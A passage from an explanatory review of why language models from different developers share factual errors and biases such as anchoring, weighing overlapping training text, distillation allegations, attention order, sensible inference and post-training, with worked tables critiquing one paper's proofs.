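where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. If both rates are 20%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. In the real data, they fell from 9.8% to 8.9% between same-family and different-family pairs, and with another type of classifier they rose slightly. Most of the agreement therefore comes from something that the developers, or the questions, have in common.

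### Five explanations and their predictions

The explanations aren't exclusive, but they predict different things.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Overlapping web text | Base models already make the same errors, and models trained on different text make different ones |
| Distillation | A model's errors resemble those of the model it learned from more than those of other models of similar ability |
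| Similar post-training | Models agree more after post-training than before it |
| Left-to-right processing | Information has more influence when it comes earlier in the prompt, whatever text the model learned from |
| Reasonable inference | Models shift less when they have better information or a reason to distrust a cue |

Overlapping training data is the most natural explanation for two models sharing a specific false belief, since a popular mistake may appear on thousands of websites. It is a less obvious explanation for a general tendency, such as giving estimates closer to whatever number appears in a prompt.

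### Learning from competitors' models

Distillation could spread errors between companies' models even if their original training text differed. The most detailed public allegations are in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The three US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation a legitimate technique but say these companies broke the US developers' terms of use.

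Chen and Li (2026) report the Chinese government's reply to the US allegations in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that US companies also use. The ministry said many US companies have distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li also object that the advisory provides no evidence.

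Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out after mid-2025. They can't have contributed to the original R1, which came out in early 2025, though DeepSeek could have used them for later versions.

The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. If distillation passes on errors, K2's mistakes should be unusually close to GPT-4o's, and K3's should be closer to Fable 5's. Testing this would require a comparison with other models of similar accuracy, because accurate models tend to agree anyway.

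Even if models were confirmed to make similar factual errors, that wouldn't show that biases transfer. The advisory mostly describes data for coding, reasoning and writing. In Owusu and Feldman's slot-machine experiment, the models distilled from R1 differed from each other about as much as the instruction-tuned ones did. The gap between Llama and Qwen was 18 percentage points for low anchors and 6 for high ones after distillation, compared with 14 and 8 after instruction tuning.

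Distillation can also happen by accident. Web text now includes many chatbot answers, so a developer that never queried a competitor's model could still train on its outputs. This makes it hard to separate distillation from overlapping web text as an explanation for the agreement.

### Does reading from left to right force a bias?

*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) argues that some biases follow from the design of language models. When most models process a word, they can attend to earlier words but not later ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that this gives early information an advantage, making anchoring and primacy (giving extra weight to what comes first) unavoidable. If they are right, models from every developer would share these biases even if their training texts had nothing in common.

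They begin their argument by adding up the attention each position receives from itself and all later positions. They claim that this total always falls from one position to the next. The table tests the claim on a three-word prompt in which each word divides one unit of attention among itself and the words before it.

| Attention pattern | Word 1 receives | Word 2 receives | Word 3 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
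| Every word divides its attention equally | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Words 2 and 3 attend mainly to word 2 | 1.10 | 1.80 | 0.10 |

In the second pattern, word 2's attention weights are 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on word 1, and word 3's are 0.9 on word 2 and 0.1 on itself. This pattern meets Wu and colleagues' stated assumptions, but word 2 receives the most attention. Their proof works only if later words attend equally to the positions being compared, but real attention depends on the words themselves.

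The theorem about anchoring has a different gap. It aims to show that a model's answer must contain some information about the anchor, but a model whose answer moved away from the anchor would also satisfy the theorem. Attention to a number also doesn't guarantee any effect on the answer. Three of the models that priced a smartwatch gave the same price every time, whichever number they had seen. Wu and colleagues roughly estimate the minimum influence at 3.2 nats, a unit of information. A yes–no answer can carry at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the estimate can't be a general minimum.

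They also prove that removing order effects by averaging over every possible order takes n! runs for n items, or 40,320 for eight. Other methods take fewer runs. For example, a program could sort the items alphabetically before the model reads them, so the order in which the user listed them would no longer matter, though the model might still favour whichever item came first in the alphabet.

The experiments support an order effect. In 12 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, an anchor placed early in an eight-sentence passage had more influence than one placed late. But the models could have learned from ordinary writing that early sentences matter, and the experiments included no model that reads in both directions for comparison.

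The team also tested 289 people, who anchored more strongly when the number came before the background information than when it came after. The predicted difference was 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, and Wu and colleagues report 0.52. However, their published averages (0.51 and 0.68) and standard deviations (0.20 and 0.23) imply a difference of about 0.79, which is above the predicted range.

### Sensible guesses can share an error

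Models might also agree because they respond sensibly to the same lack of information. All 15 models in the Fermi study overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at about two million. Good estimates can follow the same pattern, so it doesn't necessarily show a shared bias.

Suppose the answers to such problems are typically around a million, and a model's rough calculation gives a billion. If the calculation and the typical value deserve equal weight, the best guess is halfway between them in powers of ten, which is 10^7.5, or about 32 million. When the true answer is a billion, every model that reasons this way will guess too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction from the models' estimates to the true values, and it narrowed the range of the estimates further, so the models had not moved their estimates too far toward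 typical values overall.

This pattern accounts for only a small part of the agreement, explaining a median of 17% of the variation in a model's average errors across problems. With the pattern removed, those average errors still correlated across models at 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method. A faulty answer key isn't the main cause either. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 problems whose official answers looked doubtful, and removing them reduced the models' typical shared error by only 5.3%.

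### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

Left-to-right processing explains at most some effects of order. It can't explain why two models choose the same wrong option on a history or chemistry question, and it can't by itself explain why models with similar designs show different biases.

Reasonable inference is a good explanation for anchoring when the number might be informative, but not when a model follows a number that the prompt describes as random, as Qwen3-8B did. Anchoring doesn't require post-training, since base models from two families showed it. Post-training could still explain much of the agreement on other errors, because most of these studies tested only post-trained models.

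Distillation might explain why a particular Chinese model resembles a particular American one. It is a less natural explanation for the agreement among GPT, Claude and Gemini, unless their developers also trained them on one another's outputs, deliberately or through web data.

The remaining explanations are overlapping text and question difficulty, which current studies can't separate well. Kohli used human disagreement on each item to estimate difficulty, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. But items that people disagree on aren't necessarily hard for models. Cross-tuning links some biases to the base model, but it doesn't separate the effect of the training text from that of the rest of the model's design. Shared text is therefore a likely source of many shared factual errors, but agreement between developers is weak evidence that it causes their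 models' shared biases.

### Shared errors without a shared bias

A wrong answer can come from missing knowledge, bad arithmetic or a misread question. It is evidence of a cognitive bias only if an irrelevant detail in the prompt changed the answer. Studies of correlated errors can't show whether this happened because they have no control prompt.

Suppose two invented models, Rowan and Linden, estimate three quantities with and without a high anchor. The table gives their errors as percentages of the true values.

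| Quantity | Rowan, no anchor | Rowan, high anchor | Linden, no anchor | Linden, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a river | −40 | −30 | −35 | −35 |
| Height of a tower | +10 | +20 | +5 | +5 |
| Population of a town | +50 | +60 | +55 | +55 |

Rowan's and Linden's errors correlate at 0.99 both with and without the anchor, but the anchor raises each of Rowan's estimates by ten points and has no effect on Linden's. The models share almost all their errors but not the bias. Correlation ignores any shift that is the same on every question, so it can miss the consistent shift that defines a bias.

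Two models could also share a bias while making unrelated errors, if they know about different subjects but both move their answers towards every anchor. To find out whether models share a bias, researchers should compare how each model's answer shifts between the control and treatment prompts on each question.

### What outsiders can't check

To test directly whether shared training data explains the agreement, researchers would measure how much training text two developers' models have in common and check whether more overlap predicts more similar biases. Outsiders can't do this for GPT, Claude or Gemini, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training data. They also can't tell how much of the data came from other models, or whether two companies bought examples from the same supplier. Researchers therefore have to use the developer's name as a proxy for training text,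 model design and post-training combined.

On the Helm leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. The models could share weights or training data, or the leaderboard could have recorded one model's answers under both names, and the published answers aren't enough to determine which.
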